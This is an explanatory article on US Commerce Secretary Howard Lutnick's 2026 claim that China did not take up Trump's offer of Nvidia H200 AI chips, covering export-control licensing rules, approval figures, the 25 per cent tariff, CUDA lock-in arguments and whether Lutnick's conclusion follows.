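# Lutnick's claim that China did not take up Trump's offer of advanced AI chips

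## What Lutnick said, and the chips and rules he was speaking of

On 2 September 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, said that China had not taken up President Donald Trump's offer to sell it advanced American chips for artificial intelligence (AI). He also said that he saw no need to loosen export controls further. These controls ban companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require them to get permission first. The offer centred on the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Lutnick's department writes and enforces the rules on selling it to China.

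Lutnick was speaking at a press conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, alongside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Their offices had just hosted a two-day meeting of ministers from the G20 group of large economies, to which China sent a vice-minister. The meeting ended with an agreed text on new technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) reports that Lutnick had met Chinese officials the day before the press conference. When Axios asked him whether the administration would take a heavier hand with AI releases, imports and exports, he replied, "No, the opposite."

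Someone there asked whether easing the controls could come up when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September. The two governments already had unresolved disputes over export controls. In Busan in October 2025, they had agreed to a truce that suspended a set of new controls on each side for only one year, as ChinaFile explained in *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

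IANS, an Indian news agency, published the fullest account of the reply. Lutnick began, "I don't think so." He said Trump had offered to sell China the H200 and its equivalents from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and others, "and the Chinese haven't really taken it up." (The agency wrote that Trump offered "H200 chips and video chips", which is probably "Nvidia chips" misheard.) The agency paraphrased Lutnick as adding that Beijing had expressed concerns and had not purchased the chips. He said easing was unnecessary because he did not think it "accomplishes what it was intended to." Lutnick described the offer as an olive branch from Trump that the Chinese had not taken, "so I think we're just gonna let it go."

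Lutnick's forecast about the summit was his own guess, and Beijing may have had other plans. In *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, TNW relayed an account from people familiar with the preparations that China wanted to use the meeting to reopen the controls on high-end chips, though TNW had not confirmed it. Lutnick also judged that the offer had missed its purpose, but he did not say what that purpose was in the remarks IANS quoted. "Let it go" is ambiguous, but he seems to have meant dropping the idea of offering more, rather than giving up on the offer itself. He withdrew nothing, and in November a department spokesperson was still citing the January 2026 rule on H200 sales as the basis for licensing, as Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

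The factual claim is the part that records can test, and its wording matters. "Haven't really taken it up" is consistent with enquiries, orders and even a modest number of purchases. One completed sale would refute "did not buy", though enquiries and unfilled orders would not. The word "ignored" comes from a headline, and Lutnick did not use it in any remark that IANS quoted. It also doesn't fit his own account, in which the Chinese responded to the offer with concerns.

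Korean coverage suggests that Lutnick also put it more bluntly. Lee (2026), in the English edition of Seoul's Financial News, quotes him as telling the American business channel CNBC, "They did not buy the chips." Jeong Mok-hee (2026), in the Herald Economy, gives the same sentence in Korean and also credits a CNBC interview. No separate CNBC interview has come to light, and there probably was none. Both articles give the question about the summit, the remark about the offer's purpose and the olive branch in the same order as in Chapel Hill and date them to the same day, and the Reuters photograph above Jeong Mok-hee's article shows Lutnick at the G20 press conference. A third Korean reporter, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of iNews24, wrote only "according to CNBC", which would fit a channel covering the press conference. It seems safest to treat all of this as one set of remarks. "Haven't really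 taken it up" is then the best-attested English wording. He very likely also said "did not buy" in some form, but that is recorded only in paraphrase and in translation.

### AI chips and computing power

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once. An AI model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Using the model means repeatedly multiplying these by other numbers that represent the incoming text or image, then adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. The chip also has very fast memory beside it, so that it spends less time idle while data arrives.

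Developers need the chips to train a model, which means running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch. They also need them to run the trained model for users, which engineers call inference.

A rough calculation shows why developers need many chips to train a large model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a short word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real conditions. At that lower rate, training would take about 475 years on a single H200 and about 17 days on 10,000 of them working well together.

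Arguments about chip exports concern how many chips are sold as much as which ones, because a developer depends on its total computing power, the amount of calculation it can do with all the chips it owns or rents. A company with weaker chips can make up part of the gap by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, and the chips lose time passing results to one another. Running a finished AI model also takes large numbers of chips, since every question from every user requires more calculation.

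### Export controls and licences

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows such controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of American security, and also allows them to further foreign policy. According to IANS's summary, Washington says it fears the chips could strengthen China's military and surveillance. The same processor can train a shopping assistant or a system that finds ships in satellite images, and no one can tell from the hardware which it will be used for. The rules are therefore based on how powerful the chip is and who is buying it.

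Offering chips as an "olive branch" falls under the foreign-policy side of that law, and not everyone in Washington accepts using the law this way. A year earlier, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with competition with China, had complained to the Commerce Department about officials describing limits on a weaker Nvidia chip as a "negotiating chip". They wrote that this contradicted sworn testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls.

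Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls and decides licence applications. An export licence lets a named exporter send a stated quantity of a controlled item to a named buyer. The approvals that Huamani and Rugaber listed included 75,000 chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Licences can also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip remains under American jurisdiction after it leaves the United States.

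Licences for the H200 also have conditions. At a hearing in February 2026, Lutnick called them "very detailed" and said that his department had worked them out with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on how they could use the chips, he deferred to Trump.

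In legal terms, Trump's offer amounts to a change in how BIS reviews license applications. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China, with extra security requirements for applicants who wanted to qualify. Officials now judge each qualifying application on its merits, instead of denying it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise.

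These rules do not require anyone to buy chips. Huamani and Rugaber point out that approvals do not necessarily mean completed sales, and an approved order can sit unfilled for months or lapse. Counting licences instead of delivered chips over the same period could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about whether China had taken up the offer.

### Where the H200 stands

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which came just before Blackwell. Hopper also includes the H20, a chip with lower specifications that Nvidia designed for China to fall just under earlier American limits.

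The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later the company said it would resume applying for H20 licences, Rhodium Group recounted. Lutnick played down the concession, telling CNBC that China was getting "the fourth one down" rather than any of the three best American chips, Quartz reported in *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*.

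By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has more than six times the raw speed of the H20 and a little under half that of the B200, a standard Blackwell chip. The H20 does roughly 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the H200 about 990 trillion, and the B200 about 2,250 trillion.

The H200's advantage is somewhat smaller than those figures suggest when the chips are used to run models rather than train them. Running a model, or inference, often depends more on how fast a chip can read data from memory, and the H20 is not far behind on that measure. Axios (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the July reversal, made this point in a paper it circulated in Congress, calling the H20 still one of the best inference chips on the market. For training a large model from scratch, though, the H200 is much better than the H20.

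The offer never included Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Trump said in October 2025 that China would be talking to Nvidia about buying "a lot of the chips", but not that generation, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Lutnick told a Senate committee, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance." The Washington Examiner article *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* quoted him as adding that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today", a less qualified statement than the one he made in September.

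### Two governments have to agree

The Chinese government can stop its own companies from buying American chips even if the United States has licensed the sale. Jeong Seung-pil noted that it had been limiting these purchases to help its domestic industry.

By mid-May 2026 the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but none of the chips had reached them, Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who was in Beijing with Trump that week, said China would determine whether the purchases went ahead, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). TNW's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* quotes him calling it a "sovereign decision". Trump said on the flight out that Beijing "chose not to" approve the purchases because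 it wanted China to make its own chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

China may not have been solely responsible for the delay. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* reports that unnamed sources in April blamed disagreements over the terms of sale in both countries.

Because the sales needed two consents, it matters whom Lutnick meant by "the Chinese". In April he distinguished Chinese companies from the central government, which he said "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips" because it was trying to keep their investment focused on domestic industry. In September he spoke of a single party that had declined a friendly gesture. If the April account is more accurate, a Chinese company without H200s may simply have lacked permission to import them, and it could still have been looking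 for American computing power elsewhere.

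## What the American offer allowed

The H200 offer followed the same pattern as the weaker H20 in 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the chip to China, then allowed them again and asked for a share of the revenue.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. In practice this was a ban. Nvidia had built the H20 specifically for China and had large stocks of it, and it warned investors of losses of up to $5.5 billion.

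The July reversal meant that Nvidia could get licences again. In August it became public that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more, but that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

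It was unclear whether the government could lawfully take the money. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and that the export control law forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing licences. According to the same report, former officials complained that the United States had once refused China's attempts to bargain over security controls but was now bargaining over them itself.

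### From announcement to rule

Trump announced the H200 offer on social media on 8 December 2025. Nvidia could ship the chip to approved customers in China, 25 per cent would go to the United States, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. He excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. He also wrote that he had told Xi, who had "responded positively". That is a warmer reception than Lutnick described nine months later, although welcoming the announcement did not commit China to buying chips.

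Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler gave a more strategic reason in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, arguing that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

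The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into law five weeks later with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, as the 2018 export control law allows. It expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

Under the rule, an exporter gets case-by-case review if its chip falls below two technical limits and it certifies that it meets a list of conditions. All other applications face a presumption of denial. BIS and the other departments that review applications can still refuse a licence to an exporter who meets every condition.

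### How powerful a chip could be

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP measures how fast the chip calculates, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data to and from its memory.

To work out TPP, one takes the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

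1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H200 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies the operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Without that multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful when it worked with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia also advertises nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second for the H200, but the chip reaches that speed only by skipping zeros in suitable data, and the American rules exclude that speedup from TPP.

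The H20 does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,370, just under a 2,400 threshold in the 2023 American rules.

The manufacturers' specifications give these figures for the main chips in the dispute:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
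| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip is below the TPP limit of 21,000 by less than half of one per cent, which suggests that BIS chose the limit to include it. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough to include the H200 alone.

Although the H20 is well below both limits, it probably could not qualify for this route. BIS meant the rule for chips already on sale in the United States, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) interprets this as excluding models designed only for export. So the policy reversed the earlier approach, in which Nvidia made a weaker chip specifically for China. Chinese buyers could now apply for the same chip that American companies had been using, one generation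 late.

### Conditions on supply

Three of the conditions protect American buyers of chips.

An exporter may ship China and Macau up to 50 per cent of the quantity of a chip that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The regulation measures this in total TPP, which for a single model is the same as counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau, so American customers would have at least two thirds of the combined total.

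American sales are counted from the chip's release to the date of the application, so Nvidia could count all its American H200 sales since 2024. But the allowance for China would probably grow slowly from then on, however much China wanted to buy, because American companies have been moving to Blackwell.

The exporter must also certify that it has enough supply in the United States, and that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one. This covers new and existing orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so a shortage of Blackwell chips could hold up an H200 shipment.

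Finally, the exporter must certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. This seems the hardest requirement to prove. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so capacity used for an H200 could often have gone to a newer chip. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to keep production forecasts and reports on factory use, since it expects BIS to examine these claims closely.

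### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in its application. It checks the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the amount of memory and the speed of the links between chips. It may test a sample it picks from a batch instead of every chip.

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory would then lose access to case-by-case review until it found another. BIS can therefore halt shipments even after issuing licences, without changing the rule.

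### Conditions on the buyer

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist of foreign organisations, may take part in the sale. The rule does not use the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, and some approved buyers were on that list.

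The rule also covers remote access, because a ban on selling to the Chinese military would achieve little if the military could rent the same chips from the buyer. The buyer must have procedures for checking who its customers are, and the exporter must describe these procedures and the site's physical security to BIS. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Morgan Lewis calls this a significant departure for BIS, which had long held that using a chip over a network does not by itself count as an export.

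One condition also covers models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights (the parameters) of such a model to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have intended that, but a Chinese company's lawyers would have noticed.

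Much of this depends on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it finds appropriate. But American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect the chips once they are in China. The laboratory test is easier to enforce because it happens before the chips leave the United States.

### Where the chips could go

The easier review applies only to chips shipped directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse a license if the chips come from another country or if someone wants to transfer them within China, as when a company sells its spare H200s to a competitor.

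BIS also continues to presume refusal for a Chinese company's operations elsewhere. For example, Morgan Lewis notes that a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would not qualify even for a chip that its parent could apply to import into China. The firm sees this restriction as a safeguard against companies getting round the rules through intermediary countries, although it may look backwards because the chips would be harder for the Chinese state to reach in Singapore. BIS itself explains the restriction only in general terms. In November 2026, BIS added restrictions on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

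### How the 25 per cent payment works

The requirement to ship from the United States also gives the government a way to collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and sending the chips straight to China would be simplest, but the January rule requires them to go first to the United States, where the laboratory tests them.

On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS released its rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. According to Morgan Lewis, importers do not pay the tariff on chips for American data centres, research, start-ups or government use, among other purposes. It therefore applies mainly to chips passing through the United States to another country. If an H200 entered with a declared value of $20,000, the importer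 would owe $5,000 if the chip was going to Alibaba and nothing if it was going to a data centre in Texas.

The duty is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution permits, rather than a fee for a licence. It seems designed to avoid the two obstacles that the Congressional Research Service identified. It is less clear whether it would survive a lawsuit, because an exporter could argue that a duty falling almost entirely on goods bound for export is in effect an export tax. Its legal basis is still stronger than that of the 15 per cent deal for the H20, which had no published rule behind it.

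News reports usually describe the payment as a share of sales. For example, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Nvidia agreed to give the government a 25 per cent cut. A tariff is slightly different because customs officials charge it on the chip's declared value when it enters the United States, and the Chinese buyer may pay a different price. The importer owes the duty first but can try to recover it by charging the buyer more. An exporter that brings chips in for testing also risks having to pay the duty before it knows whether Beijing will let the buyer import them.

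### How many chips BIS approved

The government does not normally publish export licence applications, because they contain companies' confidential business information. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 law to release those for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in that law's history.

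The main document is a summary BIS prepared on 11 May 2026. Since December, companies had applied to sell China 3,444,160 chips of the two eligible models, the H200 and the MI325X. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, across 21 applications. Of the approved chips, 579,868 were Nvidia's and 300,000 were AMD's.

AMD has a larger share of the approved computing power than of the approved chips, because its MI325X is more powerful than Nvidia's H200. By TPP, the 300,000 MI325Xs are equivalent to nearly 400,000 H200s, or about 40 per cent of the computing power that BIS approved. Most of the argument in Washington has been about Nvidia, and Lutnick mentioned AMD only in passing.

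Some applications may still have been waiting for a decision on 11 May, and BIS may have approved others for fewer chips than the exporter wanted, so the 26 per cent is not an approval rate, and BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest. Its usual limit was 75,000 chips per licence, well below what some exporters were asking for. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). By May, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice the usual limit.

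Tencent's was the largest approval the committee singled out. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the others were 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. More than 600,000 of the approved chips were for other buyers, so the total is a poor guide to what China's best-known internet companies could get.

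Under the cap on exports, Nvidia could ship all 579,868 of its approved chips only if it had sold about 1.16 million H200s in the United States, which is plausible. AMD would need to have sold 600,000 MI325Xs there, which is more surprising because its AI chip business is much smaller. Neither company publishes sales figures for each model, so outsiders can't check. Even if sales were lower, the approvals may not have breached the cap, because it limits what a company exports and BIS could have licensed more chips than it expected anyone to ship.

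The committee said that Nvidia's applications named firms that might be fronts for smuggling. According to J News Network, the committee's summary based this on public reports that had raised questions about three firms, each named on several applications. That is a reason for BIS to look closely at those applications, but it is not evidence that the firms diverted any of these chips. Nvidia said that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", AsiaOne reported.

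Both the applications and the approvals matter for Lutnick's claim. An exporter has to name the buyer, and before any chips leave it must describe the buyer's security and how the buyer screens its own customers, which it can hardly do without the buyer's help. Requests for 3.4 million chips therefore suggest that many Chinese companies were interested enough to at least start the paperwork. They could also have asked for more than they needed, expecting BIS to cut the number. In the BIS decision records released by the committee, the approved licences were still marked "Approved, not shipped".

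### Pressure to approve faster

On the day Mast released the records, news outlets were discussing The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The article cited three people with knowledge of the matter and reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc's summary for TNW, which had not verified the report, two of the three said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

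Kessler may have acted within his powers. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review licence applications, but none has a veto. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. Overruling an objection is therefore normal. The more serious allegation is that the head of the agency pushed staff towards one answer in a review that the rule describes as case-by-case.

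Stanciuc's summary includes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department. In November, the department cited the January rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements", AsiaOne reported. That describes the conditions an applicant has to meet, but not how carefully officials checked them.

The report is also hard to connect to the figures because the BIS summary ends on 11 May, while "recent months" in a November article probably means the summer and autumn. If so, any approvals Kessler hurried through would be in addition to the 879,868, and some may date from around the time Lutnick said he was going to "let it go".

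## The case for making the offer and for going no further

In July 2025, fourteen months before he said he was ready to "let it go", Lutnick explained why the United States should sell chips to China. Nvidia had just announced that the H20 would return to the Chinese market. He told CNBC that the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that the Chinese would go on buying. Quartz quoted him as saying that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

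His remark implies that any chip sold to China has to be worse than the ones American companies use, or the United States gives up its lead, but better than anything Chinese companies can buy at home, or they won't want it. Both limits rise as Nvidia and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that is Nvidia's main rival in China, bring out new generations, so a chip that fits one year may be too weak the next.

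David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, backed the H200 sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If a Chinese company buys H200s instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei has less money to spend on its next design. It also loses the help of the buyer's engineers, who would have found faults in its software, and much of the argument for selling depends on that software.

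### What CUDA does

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. An AI chip runs small programs, called kernels, on thousands of pieces of data at once. A kernel that multiplies two large tables of numbers, for example, splits them into blocks, moves each block into the fastest memory on the chip, and works on it while the next block loads. CUDA lets programmers write kernels in a version of C++, a common programming language, and translates them into instructions for Nvidia's chips.

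Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use a framework such as PyTorch, in which multiplying two tables takes one line of code, and PyTorch calls a library of ready-made kernels. Nvidia's engineers and many outsiders have been tuning these libraries since 2007. PyTorch can instead use CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, so in principle developers can move a model to Huawei's chips without rewriting it.

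Moving a model to a different chip can take months of work. A developer that wants the most from its chips writes its own kernels for the slowest steps, and must rewrite them for the new chip. The new chip's software library may lack a fast version of some operation. A training run across thousands of chips can also fail in ways that nobody has seen before.

Suppose a Chinese chip has half the speed of an H200 on paper, and a model newly moved to it runs at only 70 per cent of the speed it could reach after careful tuning. Each chip then does 35 per cent of an H200's work, so the developer needs almost three of them to replace one H200, rather than the two that the specifications suggested. The developer's engineers can close that gap by tuning the model, but their time costs money, and few others can share the work if most developers still use Nvidia.

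People who favour selling think an old chip can do much of what a new one would to keep Chinese engineers on Nvidia's software. Most CUDA code written for a Hopper chip such as the H200 also runs on Blackwell, though the fastest kernels need retuning. A Chinese engineer who works on H200s today is therefore still writing code that suits Nvidia's later chips.

### Huang's argument about the rest of the world

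Jensen Huang has made this case more often than anyone else. He has led Nvidia throughout the dispute, except for about two weeks in November 2026 between his resignation and his return, which PBS News' *Why Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026) covers. His obvious commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and that it was a mistake "to not have those researchers build AI on American technology" (Fortune, 2025). Hawkins and Xiao (2025) reported in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that Nvidia argued restrictions would only push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Huang told reporters that he hoped to sell Blackwell in China "someday", so he did not see the older chips as the limit.

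He went into more detail in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quoted him as saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He also argued that the chips Chinese developers use affect what customers outside China buy. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. The models run best on the chips they were built on, so a company in the Middle East that wants to use one has a reason to buy from whichever company made those chips, Nvidia or Huawei. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of such models, came out on Huawei first.

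If he is right, export controls could cost Nvidia sales in countries they were never aimed at. Patel doubted that the effect was so large. He said that an open model can run on any chip and that the American developer Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Huang replied that moving a model to a different chip takes a lot of work.

They may both be right, because they had different users in mind. Anthropic has excellent engineers, and it spends so much on computing power that even a small saving can pay for months of their work. A hospital group that downloads a model just wants it to run on the day the machines arrive. But the hospital group might not have to adapt the model itself, since a cloud company can adapt a popular model once for all its customers. AI coding tools are probably also making this work cheaper. So the effect seems real, but weaker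 than Huang suggested.

Patel and Huang also disagreed about how long customers stay with a technology. According to a summary in Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Patel brought up Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones, which sold in China without locking in their buyers. Huang answered that computing was different and cited x86 and ARM, two sets of basic instructions for processors. Most PCs still use x86, which Intel introduced in 1978, because so much software depends on it.

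That is a fair example of software keeping customers in place, but Apple has moved the Mac to a different instruction set twice since 2006. It could because it controlled the whole product and was willing to put its developers through the trouble. The Chinese government doesn't control its technology companies as closely as Apple controls the Mac, but it can put a lot of pressure on them. Developers might stay with CUDA when they are free to choose and still leave it if Beijing tells them to switch.

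Patel also asked about the danger that the same chips could help China train and run models that attack American computer systems. Huang said that China already had enough computing power for this. He said it had plenty of energy and empty data centres, and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He also wanted the United States to "always be first", with American developers getting the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest chips.

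This answer is in tension with the rest of his case. If Chinese chips are already good enough for almost anything, Chinese developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia. If they are much worse, H200s would make a large difference to what those developers could build, including the things Patel was worried about. Huang's argument works best if Chinese chips are good enough that a ban would not prevent dangerous models, but troublesome enough that most developers would rather avoid them.

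### What the sales would pay for

Supporters of selling also argue that Nvidia can spend its revenue from China on designing its next chips in the United States, and that this money does not go to Huawei. Nvidia reported about $17 billion of sales to China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue.

The H200 would probably not have restored anything close to the old share. In May 2026 analysts expected a working export system to bring back $3.5 billion to $4 billion a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia's revenue had passed $200 billion in its latest financial year, so this would have added less than 2 per cent, even before the government took its 25 per cent. Nvidia could pay for its research without that money. The same few billion dollars would matter more to Huawei, whose AI chip business is far smaller, so holding Huawei back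 is a stronger argument for the offer than funding Nvidia.

### How the Americans came to speak of refusal

Lutnick does not appear to have been the main force behind the H200 offer. In November 2025 he said the decision was Trump's and that the president was hearing from "lots of different advisers", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Trump announced the offer two weeks later.

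Four days after the announcement, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips." He was going by news reports, and he thought China had worked out the American strategy and was choosing its own chips instead. Bloomberg wrote that he was no longer sure the approach would work. It was very early to judge, because BIS did not publish its rule until a month later, and no Chinese company could yet have turned down a chip it was able to buy under the new policy. But Sacks did identify a real weakness, since it's harder to make customers dependent when they know that is the plan, and Lutnick had described it on television.

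When Lutnick blamed the Chinese central government in his Senate testimony of April 2026, he also said he understood that Chinese cloud companies "want to buy these chips", the Washington Examiner reported. He was discussing top-quality chips with Senator Jeanne Shaheen when he said the Chinese had not bought any, so he may have meant only Blackwell chips. He later said he understood that China had been unable to get H200s either.

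Lutnick was also defending the upper limit of the offer, promising that the best chips were not for sale. Senator Chris Coons was unconvinced, because the H200s were still "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to". Coons meant this as a criticism, but by Lutnick's rule from the previous July it was a reason to expect China to buy them, since chips that powerful would be well ahead of what it could build.

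In May, Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases, which agreed with Lutnick's testimony. According to Tom's Hardware, there had been real demand, since Chinese companies had placed orders with Nvidia earlier in the year and later told it they couldn't go through with them. Trump was still hopeful and told reporters that "something could happen". By September, Lutnick had much the same explanation for the lack of sales, but he no longer expected the situation to change.

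### Does Lutnick's conclusion follow?

Lutnick's answer in Chapel Hill was short, and part of the reasoning was missing. Written out in full, it would go something like this:

1. Trump offered to sell China the H200 and comparable chips.
2. He made the offer for a purpose, which required China to take it up.
3. China did not take it up, so the offer did not achieve its purpose.
4. A more generous offer would not achieve it either.
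5. Easing the controls further is therefore unnecessary.

In the remarks IANS quoted, Lutnick never claimed that a more generous offer would fail. The conclusion does not follow without that claim, because a buyer who turns down an older chip may still want a newer one.

Whether a better offer would have worked depends on why China held back. If the H200 was too old, Blackwell might have sold. If the conditions were the problem, BIS could have eased them without offering a better chip. If Chinese buyers feared Washington would change its mind again, they might have wanted a promise of steady supply. If Beijing was protecting Huawei, the effect of offering Blackwell is hard to predict, because Blackwell would help Chinese AI developers more than the H200 would, but also take more business from Chinese chipmakers.

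Some evidence suggests that China had little interest in better American chips. Hawkins and Xiao noted that Beijing discouraged companies from using the H20 after Washington allowed its sale in 2025. Beijing then held back the much faster H200 too. But TNW reported that China hoped to reopen the issue of controls on high-end chips at the September summit, which suggests that it did want them, although it may have objected to the controls on principle.

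Lutnick's earlier statements don't settle it either. His rule from July 2025 was that Chinese companies stop buying when the chip on offer is no longer a step ahead, and the remedy is a better chip. In April 2026, however, he said that the companies wanted the H200 and their government was an obstacle. If so, a faster chip alone would not have solved the problem, and someone needed to persuade Beijing. A meeting between Trump and Xi would have been a natural place to try.

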